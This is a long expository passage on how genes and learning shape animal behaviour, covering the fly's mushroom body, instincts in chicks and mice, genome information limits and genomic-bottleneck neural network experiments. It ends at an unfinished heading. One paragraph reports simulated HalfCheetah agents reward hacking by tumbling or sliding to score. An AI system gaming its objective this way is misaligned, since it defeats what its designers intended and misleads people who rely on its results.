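The fly now avoids odour A but is almost indifferent to odour B. If each odour activated half of the Kenyon cells, unrelated odours would share half of their active cells, and the lesson about A would also strongly affect the fly's response to B. Sparse activity lets the fly store many separate lessons in one small set of connections. The last row also shows how a reversal can work, with a new lesson cancelling the old one without erasing it. This scheme doesn't explain why Foley's flies reversed faster than they first learned.

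*Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence* (2025) contrasts the fruit fly's mushroom body with deep artificial networks, which usually learn from large datasets by passing an error signal back through all their layers. The mushroom body keeps its input wiring fixed and adjusts its output connections locally as the fly goes about its life.

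Such a circuit may be able to do more than learn whether a smell is good or bad. Honeybees can apparently learn the concepts of "same" and "different", for instance by choosing whichever of two new patterns matches one they have just seen. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, built a model of the bee's mushroom body that learned these tasks about as quickly and as well as real bees. The model shows that the tasks don't require anything like a mammal's cortex, though it doesn't prove that bees solve them the same way.

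### The odour pathway that needs no lessons

The neurons that carry odour signals to the mushroom body also branch into a neighbouring region, the lateral horn, where the connections follow a more regular plan. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, particular zones there receive signals from the parts of the smell centre linked to attraction and to aversion, so a smell's meaning seems to depend partly on where its signal arrives. Most researchers think the lateral horn handles innate responses and the mushroom body learned ones, although there is growing evidence that the two interact.

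Some innate responses to odour are very specific. Fruit flies with no experience of citrus prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a citrus chemical, which helps protect their young from parasitic wasps. A scent that male flies give off makes females more willing to mate, and makes other males more aggressive and less inclined to court. The sense organs of both sexes respond to it in much the same way, and the difference comes from wiring deeper in the nervous system, including lateral horn neurons that connect differently in males.

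Innate responses, like the water fleas' helmets, can also vary with circumstances, so flexibility alone doesn't show learning. A hungry fly reacts to food smells differently from a well-fed one, and a higher concentration of the same chemical can activate extra receptors and turn attraction into aversion.

Two pathways would explain why the greenhouse flies shifted their preferences without reversing them. If both pathways influence the same decision, a lesson adds to or subtracts from the inherited preference. Suppose the lateral horn contributes +60 for orange. The lesson in the table above contributes −50, so the fly would still slightly prefer orange.

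### Rich instincts in larger animals

Deer mice are a good counterexample to the converse of Zador's claim, that larger and longer-lived animals have fewer or simpler instincts. They dig like their biological parents even when another species raises them. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface, while the common deer mouse digs a short entrance tunnel and no escape tunnel. Hopi Hoekstra's group at Harvard crossed the two species and traced the length of the entrance tunnel to a few regions of the genome and the presence of an escape tunnel to one.

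Domestic chicks are even easier to study, because they can walk and peck within hours of hatching and experimenters can control everything they see beforehand. A chicken can live for several years, and its brain has about 220 million neurons, roughly three times as many as a mouse's. *Origins of Knowledge* describes tests in which newly hatched chicks, with no relevant experience, prefer:

- a pattern with two spots above and one below, like a simple face, over other arrangements of the same parts;
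- points of light that move like the joints of a walking animal, over the same points rotating rigidly;
- an object that starts moving by itself, over one that moves only after another object hits it.

All three preferences would draw a chick towards its mother. The chick then imprints, which means it becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets, and it will follow a box if that is what it meets first. So the chick inherits a rough idea of what a mother is and learns what its own looks like.

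Some early preferences depend on experience before birth. Ducklings prefer the call of their own species partly because they hear their own voices while still in the egg. This is a borderline case of innate behaviour, since a duckling's voice resembles the call it will later respond to. The chicks' visual preferences are clearer cases, because chicks see no faces or walking hens before they hatch.

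Humans have similar preferences. Within hours of birth, babies follow a face-like pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled one. Children aged 8 to 16 who had been blind from early life fell for two well-known illusions of length as soon as they gained sight. So animals that learn a great deal don't necessarily inherit less. They may learn in addition to what they inherit, and chicks hatch with much of their behaviour ready despite having fairly large brains.

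### Filling in the blanks

Defenders of the thesis can accept all of the learning experiments. Zador argues that evolution supplies a scaffold and experience fills in the contents, and he gives faces as an example. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, but each monkey has to learn the particular faces around it. Similarly, a fly inherits a dislike of bitter food and an interest in fruit, and learns which fruit is bitter. The worm learns which smell goes with hunger, and the jellyfish learns how a nearby root looks. The honeybee inherits the dance and learns to perform it neatly. In each case the animal already had the movements and the sense of what is good or bad, and learning connected them to new signals.

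This reply is strong, but it can become impossible to test. If researchers identify an open slot only after an animal has learned something, every success confirms the theory. To be useful, it has to let researchers predict what an animal won't learn. Prepared learning gives it some support, since flies bred where only smells were reliable came to learn better from smells than from colours. The honeybees that can't learn to avoid flowers with crab spiders may be another case, though a bee that the spider catches also has little chance to learn.

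The puzzle box is the hardest case for this view. Wild bumblebees have to work out how to get into complicated flowers, so they may well have evolved to be able to learn to push parts aside for a visible reward. Pushing an unrewarded tab first appears to fall outside what they evolved to learn, because bees wouldn't do it on their own. Yet five bees learned it from a demonstrator, so their inherited tendencies made it difficult to learn but not impossible.

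Judging by the mushroom body, a slot can take in a wide range of inputs but have a narrow range of outputs. A fly can learn about nearly any smell. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 active cells from 2,000, so the circuit can in principle tell apart far more odours than any fly will meet. But everything the fly learns passes through a few dozen output neurons, which mostly push it towards a smell or away from it, so it can't learn many kinds of thing about each smell.

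### One learning mechanism, differently tuned

In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, Arnon Lotem and Joseph Halpern accept that some associations are innate but argue that genes shape cognition mainly by setting how an animal learns, including what it pays attention to and how quickly its memories form and fade. Evolution could have produced very different minds by adjusting one basic learning process, just as it turned one set of limb bones into legs, wings and flippers.

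In one model, each encounter with something strengthens the animal's memory of it, and the memory fades between encounters unless it reaches a threshold and becomes permanent. For example, each encounter might add 1 unit, with a loss of 0.1 units a minute and a threshold of 4. An animal that meets something every five minutes then gains a net half unit with each encounter after the first, and the memory becomes permanent after about half an hour. If the encounters are ten minutes apart or more, the memory fades completely between them and never becomes permanent. This filters out coincidences if evolution has matched these values to how often important things occur. If the threshold is too high, the animal forgets useful facts, and if it is too low, the animal learns from coincidences.

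The settings matter even more for what Lotem and Halpern call chunking, which means treating a combination of things as a unit with its own meaning. An animal that knows 20 things could form 1,048,555 combinations, most of them useless. Chunking too readily can also mislead an animal such as the cleaner fish, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. A cleaner gets two meals if it serves a visiting fish before a resident, because residents wait for their turn and visitors leave. Occasionally, a cleaner that serves the resident first also gets two meals, because a new visitor replaces the one that left. A fish that learns from these rare sequences will draw the wrong conclusion. Lotem and Halpern think this explains why only experienced cleaners solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, adult cleaner fish did better on a task of this kind than capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans,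 despite their much smaller brains.

Lotem and Halpern apply the same idea to the gap between humans and other animals. People quickly learn to tell the sequence AB from BA, while other animals need hundreds of trials and may still get only 60 to 85% right. Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues think humans have a separate mechanism for representing order. Lotem and Halpern argue that a change in the timing of signals within a shared mechanism would be enough to explain the gap. They also argue that most animals do better without this change, because an animal that treats every order as different finds it harder to generalise.

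On this view, a small animal's genes may mostly specify a good learner for one way of life, not finished behaviours. This fits the flies that Mery and Kawecki bred, which became better at tasks unlike the one they were selected on. But the evidence for chunking comes mainly from simulations and from explanations of results that were already known. The units in the model don't correspond to particular neurons, and Lotem and Halpern say that the model may not be entirely accurate. It also explains little about complex inherited actions such as digging an escape tunnel, where the genes supply much more than settings for learning.

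### Do longer-lived species learn more?

If a short life limits learning, longer-lived species should rely on it more. None of the experiments described here tests this directly, because none compares species with different lifespans on the same task. Results from different tasks, such as a jellyfish's collisions and a fly's choice of fruit, have no obvious common scale. The available comparisons between species mostly concern habitat and way of life.

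Beetles are useful for studying this because their more than 380,000 known species live in very different ways. In a review described by the Royal Entomological Society (2025), Jiří Dvořáček and Dalibor Kodrík found that some beetles have mushroom bodies as simple as a fly's, while others have complex ones like a bee's. Close relatives can differ greatly, and unrelated species with similar ways of life often have similar mushroom bodies. Dvořáček and Kodrík attribute this pattern mainly to how much information each species has to process. However, the size and form of a brain region are only indirect evidence of how much an animal learns.

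Bees and flies also fit poorly with the idea that longer-lived animals learn more. A honeybee has roughly 340,000 Kenyon cells, more than a third of its brain's neurons, while a fruit fly has 4,000 to 5,000, or 3 to 4%. Yet a summer worker bee dies sooner than a laboratory fly. The bee has to return to the same nest, so remembering places and flowers is far more useful to her.

Comparing animals of the same species helps show how environment affects learning, because their typical lifespan is roughly the same. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, remembered a lesson longer if they came from a changeable river than from a stable pond. Seiter and Schausberger (2016), in *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, expected a similar difference between wild mites and mites from a commercial breeder, where food was plentiful and never varied. They exposed young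 mites to thrips, insects that are hard to catch, and later timed how quickly the mites attacked one as adults. Breeding in a uniform environment had not reduced learning.

Diet did seem to matter. Early experience of thrips made adult mites attack sooner if their line had been raised on spider mites, but not if it had been raised on pollen for many generations. Seiter and Schausberger interpret this as a loss of learning. However, the pollen-raised mites attacked quickly whether or not they had met thrips before, so experience could not have sped them up much.

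The relationship between learning and lifespan within a species is also inconsistent. Flies that Burger and colleagues selected for learning lived shorter lives. Zwoinska and colleagues studied worms with a mutation in a gene that helps regulate other genes. These worms matured faster and died sooner under stressful light, and they also learned less well to avoid butanone. After training they scored about 0.39 and normal worms scored 0.13, where a lower score means stronger avoidance. This difference was significant in one analysis (P = 0.01) but not in another (P = 0.07), and the mutants learned normally when butanone came with food. One gene can affect many traits, so neither result shows how lifespan and learning evolve together across species.

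## How can a small genome specify a working brain?

An animal has an innate ability only if development has built the circuit for it. Development works largely from the genome, so the information in the genome limits how much wiring an animal can inherit in detail. DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds, so each base can carry two bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

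### Three animals, three counts

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has about 100 million bases, enough to hold 200 million bits. The connections among the worm's 302 neurons can be recorded in a grid with a row and a column for each neuron and a yes or no in every square. Shuvaev and colleagues note that this grid takes 302², or about 90,000, bits. That is less than 0.05% of the genome's capacity, and recording the strength of each connection would increase the number of bits only by a small factor.

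For a large brain, listing only the connections that exist takes less space than a grid, where nearly every square would mark a missing connection. Each entry in the list names the neuron at the far end of a connection, and identifying one of *N* neurons takes log₂*N* bits. Zador calculates the total for humans. With about 100 billion neurons, each name takes 37 bits, and with at least 1,000 synapses per neuron there are at least 10¹⁴ names to store, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion bases, which hold six billion bits, a little under a gigabyte. The list would need about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome holds, and using lower estimates of the number of human neurons would not change that ratio much.

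The fruit fly falls in between. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024) puts its genome at about 165 million bases, or about 330 million bits at two bits per base. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 2,700,513 connections of at least five synapses each. Naming one of those neurons takes about 17 bits, so listing each neuron's targets takes about 46 million bits, or 14% of the genome.

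The answer is very different if the list includes weak connections. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on the male fly, reports 25.6 million links between about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Listing them all would take about 440 million bits, a third more than the genome can hold.

| Animal | Genome capacity (bits) | Wiring description (bits) | Wiring as a share of the genome |
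| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ (full grid) | under 0.05% |
| Fruit fly, strong connections in the brain | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁷ (list) | 14% |
| Fruit fly, all links in the brain and nerve cord | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁸ (list) | about 130% |
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ (list) | about 600,000 times too large |

The smaller figure for the fly is probably the more relevant one. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that strong connections are more likely than weak ones to recur from one fly to the next, and a genome needs to specify only what recurs. A fly genome could therefore hold the list in principle, but the list would take up one-seventh of the genome's bits.

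### What the count leaves out

Besides wiring the brain, a genome encodes the proteins that every cell needs and guides the growth of every other organ, and much of the DNA in many species has no known function. *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every position in the human genome matters to the brain, and argues that the genome would be too small to specify every connection even if every position did.

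Genome length is also a poor guide to how much information an animal uses. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours. Khan and Venkatesan report that the house fly has 1.5 billion bases, nine times as many as the fruit fly, but a similar number of neurons. Much of the extra DNA in very long genomes is repeated sequences, which add length but little information.

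The estimate of how much information is needed to specify a brain is just as rough. A list of connections leaves out their strengths and the chemical properties of each neuron, so the true requirement is larger. *Lost in translation* objects that such lists treat a neuron like a transistor, which differs from its neighbours only in what it connects to.

A much larger correction lowers the estimate, because a list can describe any wiring, including wiring with no pattern, and real brains are highly patterned. *Constructive connectomics* puts a naive description of the mouse brain's wiring at roughly 10 terabytes, and argues that this overestimates the information needed because it allows for far too many possible brains. Similarly, listing the color of every square on a million-square chessboard takes a million bits, but one sentence can describe the pattern.

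The human brain has too many connections for the genome to list them all, but that doesn't show how much information the innate part of a brain needs. The worm's genome has room for a complete list, but that doesn't prove it contains one. Zador describes the worm as the extreme case, in which a genome can encode something like a lookup table. Growing worm neurons still have to find their partners by responding to molecules around them, as neurons in larger animals do.

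### Rules instead of lists

A short rule can specify a network of any size. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid whether there are a hundred or a billion neurons. Zador concedes that a brain wired only this way would probably not be very interesting.

Distance does explain a good deal of real wiring, though. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, found that more than 71% of the fly's strong connections join neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, although fewer than 3% of all pairs are that close. Knowing this shortens each entry in the fly's list by about

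0.71 × log₂(0.71/0.03) + 0.29 × log₂(0.29/0.97) ≈ 2.7 bits

Distance therefore saves roughly a sixth of the 17 bits. The rest has to come from rules that tell nearby neurons apart.

Neurons carry surface molecules that can serve as tags, which a growing nerve fibre can use to recognise its targets. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* uses a simple model in which each neuron has a barcode showing which tags are present. Five tags give 32 possible neurons. One rule might connect every neuron that has tags 1 and 3 but not 2 to every neuron that has tags 1 and 2 but not 3. Four neurons fit each description, so this one rule makes 16 connections.

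With five tags, a rule sets each tag on each side to "present", "absent" or "doesn't matter". These ten three-way choices take about 16 bits, while listing the same 16 connections by naming both ends would take 160. With 17 tags, enough for 131,072 neurons, a rule that fixes seven tags on each side joins 1,024 neurons to 1,024 others. This specifies more than a million connections in about 54 bits. But every exception needs another rule, so tags save space only if useful wiring comes in blocks.

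The fly's wiring does seem to come in blocks. Dorkenwald and colleagues' map comes with labels for more than 8,400 types of neuron, an average of about 17 neurons per type. Berg and colleagues call cell types the fundamental unit of conservation between brains, and matched more than 96% of the neurons in the male brain to a type found in females. If each type connects strongly to 20 others, a guess based on the average neuron's 20 or so partners, listing those connections by type would take 8,400 × 20 × 13 bits. That is about 2.2 million bits, less than 1% of the genome and about a twentieth of the neuron-by-neuron list.

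That list still doesn't determine which members of one type connect to which members of another. Where the brain has a repeating structure, a neuron's position can determine this. About 65% of the neurons that lie wholly inside the fly's brain are in its visual areas, where many types recur in column after column across the field of view. A development process that can build one column can build hundreds with few extra instructions. Zador adds that neuroscientists have long speculated that the mammalian neocortex, which is the folded outer layer of the brain in humans, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

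Another way to look for patterns is to check whether a network can be described more briefly than a random one. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* applied this test to the connectomes of several small animals. In all of them, many pairs of neurons connected in both directions, and neurons differed more in their number of partners than chance would predict. Some also contained small circuits that recurred more often than expected, but the connectome of the worm's head did not. This may be because a network of a few hundred neurons provides less evidence of such patterns, or because the worm's genome is large enough to specify irregular wiring.

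The way a brain grows can supply some of the instructions for wiring it. *Constructive connectomics* starts from the fact that all of an animal's neurons descend from a single cell through repeated divisions. Related cells tend to have similar patterns of active genes and to end up near one another, so the family tree leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain. A growing fibre can follow these gradients, so the genome doesn't have to store a map of its route.

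Rules can also leave details to chance. The inputs to the Kenyon cells of the fly's mushroom body are nearly random, so development may need little more than a rule that each cell receives input from six or seven neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that later work has found some departures from randomness, but these cells also vary a lot between flies.

### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reject the common comparison of the genome to a blueprint, because stretches of DNA don't correspond to parts of a body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the finished object. A blueprint also contains no instructions for building the object, and it doesn't allow for the differences that appear even between genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions.

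Ernst Mayr helped to introduce the idea of a genetic program in 1961. Mitchell and Cheney prefer this metaphor to that of a blueprint because a program describes a process. But they think it also suggests a series of explicit instructions, and biologists have found nothing like that in DNA.

Their alternative comes from machine learning. An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle layer. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into a short set of numbers called latent variables. Its second half, the decoder, expands those numbers back into a picture. After training on many horses, the decoder can produce pictures of horses that never existed. In a common version, the variational autoencoder, the middle layer holds ranges of likely values instead of exact ones, so the pictures vary in detail.

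In the analogy, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, evolution is the encoder and the growing embryo is the decoder. Apart from the make-up of proteins and similar molecules, DNA directly determines only how strongly molecules bind to one another and to the DNA itself. These affinities influence which genes are active in which cells, and so which types of cell appear and where. Much of the rest of development follows from physics and chemistry, without any instructions. Unlike an artificial decoder, an embryo has to build itself while it is decoding, because each new type of cell uses the same DNA differently.

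Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957, in which a ball rolls down a landscape of branching valleys. The ball represents a developing cell, and each valley leads to a different type of cell. Ropes underneath pull the surface into shape, and each rope is tied to a peg that represents a gene. Several ropes pull on every valley, and one peg can affect many valleys. If brain wiring works like this, it makes no sense to look for a single gene behind a particular synapse, because most connections depend on many genes, most of which also affect many other connections.

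It is then hard to see how selection could change one behaviour without disturbing others. Mitchell and Cheney answer that a combination of many small genetic changes can shift one trait while its effects on other traits cancel out. Some programs that generate faces let users change a face's age or expression separately, although they store no single number for either. Animal breeders do something similar when they select for one trait. Some behaviours seem to have a simpler genetic basis. Researchers traced the deer mouse's escape tunnel, for example, to one region of the genome.

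The autoencoder analogy is weakest for evolution. An autoencoder's encoder reads each picture, and training compares the output with the original. Nothing reads an adult animal's brain back into its DNA, and selection only makes some genomes more common than others. Mitchell and Cheney list as open questions how evolution assigns credit to particular changes and what the "data format" of the genome might be. Their proposal is a framework that so far makes few testable predictions.

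### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested part of this idea with the genomic bottleneck algorithm, which uses two kinds of artificial network. The p-network (for "phenotype", an animal's observable characteristics) does the task, and a much smaller g-network (for "genome") generates the p-network's connections.

They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The p-network had 784 input units, one for each pixel, 800 middle units and 10 output units, one for each digit, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. Every unit also had a label of ten binary digits, standing in for molecular tags. A pixel's label gave its row and column, written so that the labels of neighbouring pixels differed in only one binary digit. A middle unit's label was a serial number.

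The g-network takes the labels of two units, 20 digits in all, and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair produces the whole p-network. In practice there were three g-networks, one for the connections into the middle layer, one for the connections out of it and one for the thresholds of the middle units. In the main version, the three g-networks and ten numbers stored directly had a total of 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer than the p-network.

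Training alternated between the two kinds of network:

1. Train the p-network on 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set, starting from random connection strengths.
2. Train the g-networks to predict the resulting strengths from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's strengths with the g-networks' predictions, and return to the first step.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the p-network as the g-networks had generated it, with no further training and on images it had never seen. They wrote the goal as minimising

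*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

where *E*₀ is the p-network's error before any training, *H* is the amount of information in the genome *G*, and *γ* sets how much a longer genome counts against it. In practice they chose a size for the g-networks and then minimised the error.

An ordinary trained network would be hard to compress in this way, because nothing in training makes a connection's strength predictable from its position. Alternating the steps pushes the p-network towards solutions that do the task well and follow a pattern simple enough for the g-network to reproduce.

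Deeper networks needed an extra step, because an untrained g-network generates a nine-layer network that no signal gets through, and training can't start. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore blended the trained strengths with the g-networks' predictions. In round *n* the trained strengths had a weight of e^(−*n*/20) and the predictions had the rest, so the predictions made up 63% of the mixture by round 20 and more than 99% by round 100.

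### What the compressed networks could do

The researchers ran the same procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. They compared several sizes of g-network:

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained without compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
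| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers randomly shuffled the generated MNIST connections, keeping the same strengths but putting them in the wrong places, the score fell to 10%, which is what guessing gives on both tasks. The g-network had therefore stored where the connections should go as well as how strong they usually are.

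The compression ratios look more impressive than they are, because standard networks have more parameters than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues cite work showing that engineers can delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss in performance. Even so, 1,973 numbers are far too few to list the values and positions of a tenth of 636,010 parameters.

The method also worked on two Atari video games. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, almost all of the trained skill survived about 3,500-fold compression. But fitting just the list of the human brain's connections into the genome would require about 600,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that large ratios become easier as networks grow, because the number of tags needed to label each neuron uniquely grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Seventeen tags would be nearly enough for a fly,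 and 37 would be enough for a human. This sets a minimum size for the g-network but doesn't show that a network of that size could generate a useful brain.

The task most like an animal's was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal earns points for running fast and loses some for effort. Without compression, trained cheetahs often scored well in ways the designers did not intend, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding along on their backs. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheetahs generated by a compressed genome ran normally from the first attempt.

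The researchers then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed cheetahs did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts, while those that started with a complete copy of the old trained network improved much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues think the copied cheetahs first had to unlearn their odd ways of moving. The compression was only 4.9-fold, so the result supports a mild limit on what a network inherits but is weak evidence about the severe limit in mammals.

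Compression sometimes also helped with a new task. Networks that started with compressed CIFAR-10 connections learned to read photographs of house numbers as fast as those that started with a full copy, despite inheriting 92 times fewer numbers. The compressed version was faster when only the first layer or the first two were transferred. With the first layer alone, it reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections. Early layers seem to hold general visual features and late layers details of the original task.

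### Where the algorithm falls short

Networks that started with connections compressed on MNIST learned Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing, a little more slowly than networks that started from scratch. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that MNIST's digits are too simple to force a network to learn general features of images. If so, how well an inherited circuit transfers depends on the tasks its ancestors faced as well as on how tight the bottleneck was.

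Compression didn't speed up later learning on CIFAR-10 either. The compressed networks started with higher scores, but then improved along the same curve as a network trained from random connections to the same score. In this experiment, inheritance gave the networks a head start but didn't improve their ability to learn, which bears on Zador's claim that inherited wiring allows animals to learn very rapidly. The house-number and cheetah results do show faster learning, but only on tasks that were new to the network.

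The algorithm also differs from evolution in that each round of the p-network's training changes the g-network directly, as if animals could write what they had learned into their genes. This is Lamarckian inheritance, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is biologically unrealistic, but say that its overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution and that the Baldwin effect can produce something similar.

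The experiments show that networks can be both skilled and highly compressible, and this result doesn't depend on how the researchers found them. The experiments show much less about whether natural selection could find such networks, because selection gets about one result per life, while the training algorithm gets a correction for every connection.

### Other ways to grow a network

The idea of generating connections from a compact code predates this algorithm. In HyperNEAT, a 2009 method, an evolving program takes the positions of two neurons and returns the connection between them. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) adds the animal's age as an input, so that one evolved program can wire a controller at every stage of growth. The researchers decide in advance which neurons are present at each age and where they are. The work addresses a growing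 animal's need for a brain that functions while it is still changing, which the digit experiments leave out.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (June 2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues studied repeated modules by training networks on two memory tasks. In one, the network received a stream of 0s and 1s and had to output whether the last *n* digits contained an odd or an even number of 1s, for every *n* up to some limit. They trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons to handle *n* = 2. Once it was more than 98% accurate, they froze its internal wiring and added a copy for *n* = 3, and so on. From then on, training changed only the links between modules and the connections to the outputs.

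When ordinary training sets the links directly, the number of parameters grows with the number of modules and with the square of their size. Reaching *n* = 40 with 80-neuron modules takes 38 sets of 6,400 links, or about 243,000 parameters. A g-network that computes each link's strength from the two neurons and the module's position needs only about 3,000, by a rough count. The two approaches solved equally hard versions of the task.

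The generated links were also much more alike across modules, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for links set directly. In networks with small modules, the generated links withstood random noise better. But the researchers added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, although their links differed in scale. If the generated links were stronger, the same noise would have disturbed them proportionally less. Some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

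Hamidi and colleagues still had to train the output connections, and they designed the copying of modules. Their study shows that a small code can generate useful connections between repeated modules, but it leaves open whether evolution would produce such modules on its own.

Other researchers simulate growth. *MorphoNAS* (2025) describes a genome that specifies three morphogens, chemicals that spread through an artificial tissue and control when cells divide, turn into neurons and send out fibres. One evolved genome grew a network with exactly the 31 neurons and 87 connections that the researchers had set as the target. But a list of 87 connections needs only about 430 bits, and the genome's roughly 20 settings would take about as many or more at ordinary computer precision, so growth rules save space only for much larger networks.

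*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown in a similar way were 8.4 times as likely as randomly wired ones to be competent. Letting connections change with activity during the network's life added some ability, but the grown wiring mattered more. The comparison is limited because only 65 of the random networks were competent, and their connection strengths followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks. The study also didn't test other compact codes such as HyperNEAT, so the advantage may come from compression in general rather than from growth.

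Wiring grown from developmental rules doesn't always give a network innate skill. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated the growth of mouse cortex from a single stem cell, using rules drawn from data on gene activity. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 became mature neurons. The resulting circuit performed at chance on MNIST digits before training but got about 90% right after one pass through the data. Zhou takes this as evidence that development builds circuits suited to rapid learning. However, many ordinary networks with random wiring also reach about 90% on MNIST after one pass, so the result is weak evidence without a comparison.

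### Does a tighter bottleneck mean more learning?

Zador expects the genomic bottleneck to favour simple, general wiring that lets animals function well from birth. Khan and Venkatesan argue, by contrast, that if a genome can't specify enough of the wiring, learning has to supply the rest. They therefore predict that animals whose genomes are smaller relative to their brains should learn more, and they say that a comparison of species from the worm to the honeybee illustrates this pattern.

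Dividing genome capacity by the number of neurons gives a rough measure of how tight the bottleneck is:

| Animal | Genome capacity per neuron (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Worm | about 660,000 |
| House fly | about 30,000 |
| Southern house mosquito | about 12,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 2,400 |
| Honeybee | about 520 |
| Human | about 0.07 |

The two ends of this table look right, since humans learn far more than worms, but we can't use the measure to tell whether animals learn more because their genomes are too small or because their brains are large. From worm to human, the number of neurons rises almost 300-million-fold while genome capacity rises only 30-fold, so the measure is little more than the inverse of brain size. Khan and Venkatesan's comparison also covers neurons, genomes, body size, lifespan, parenting and eggs, but it has no measure of learning.

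The house fly and the fruit fly would make a better test, because they have similar numbers of neurons but genomes of very different lengths. The prediction implies that fruit flies, whose genome is shorter, should rely more on learning. Khan and Venkatesan give no data on this, and even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because much of the house fly's extra DNA probably has nothing to do with its brain.

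Artificial networks allow a more direct test, and the results are mixed. When Shuvaev and colleagues tightened the bottleneck on MNIST from 322-fold to 1,038-fold compression, the gap between the inherited and fully trained scores grew from 4 to 19 points. When they tightened it on CIFAR-10 from 92-fold to 361-fold, the gap grew from 13 to 33 points. Tighter bottlenecks left more to learn, as Khan and Venkatesan expect.

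But the compressed networks didn't become better learners. They closed the gap only because the researchers gave all of them the same effective training method and plenty of examples. An animal has to inherit its ability to learn, which takes up space in the genome, and it has to live long enough to use that ability. Lange and Sprekeler's short-lived agents never explored, even when they would often have gained from adapting. In a short-lived animal, a tight bottleneck might simply make behaviour worse.

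In the fly's mushroom body, development leaves the input wiring largely to chance, and the fly then learns by adjusting the output connections. The genome has room to specify the input wiring. Listing six or seven inputs, chosen from 150 neurons, for each of about 4,000 Kenyon cells would take about 190,000 bits, or less than 0.06% of the genome. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be why these connections vary. More likely, they vary because no fixed wiring could anticipate which odours will matter to a particular fly.

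## Does an animal's wiring alone produce its behaviour?

If a fly's behaviour comes mostly from hardwired circuits, a computer simulation that copies those circuits should behave somewhat like a fly. Researchers can now test this because they have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm and of a fruit fly. Several simulations built on these maps feed, groom, see or walk in a lifelike way, but in each case the modellers added something the map did not contain.

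### What the maps cover

The worm's wiring map is the oldest, and its history is a reason for caution. The map shows which of the 302 neurons connect to which, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits its target, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have tried for decades to simulate the worm's behaviour from it. A peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 modelling experiment, called those attempts "largely unsatisfying".

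In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of the brain of one seven-day-old female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs and wings.

The September 2026 map of a male fly covers the brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,700 neurons. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven electron microscopes. Berg and colleagues estimate that correcting the computer's tracing then took 44 person-years.

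This map includes essentially every traceable neuron, but the software that detected its synapses missed nearly one in five, and nearly one in five of those it marked were false. Only 40.1% of the map's synaptic connections join two neurons that people have checked, mainly because the thin branches on the receiving side are hard to trace back to the right cell.

Berg and colleagues also compared the male's brain with the female maps and found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in form, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Males court and females lay eggs, so a small share of the wiring may account for large differences in innate behaviour.

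### How alike are two flies?

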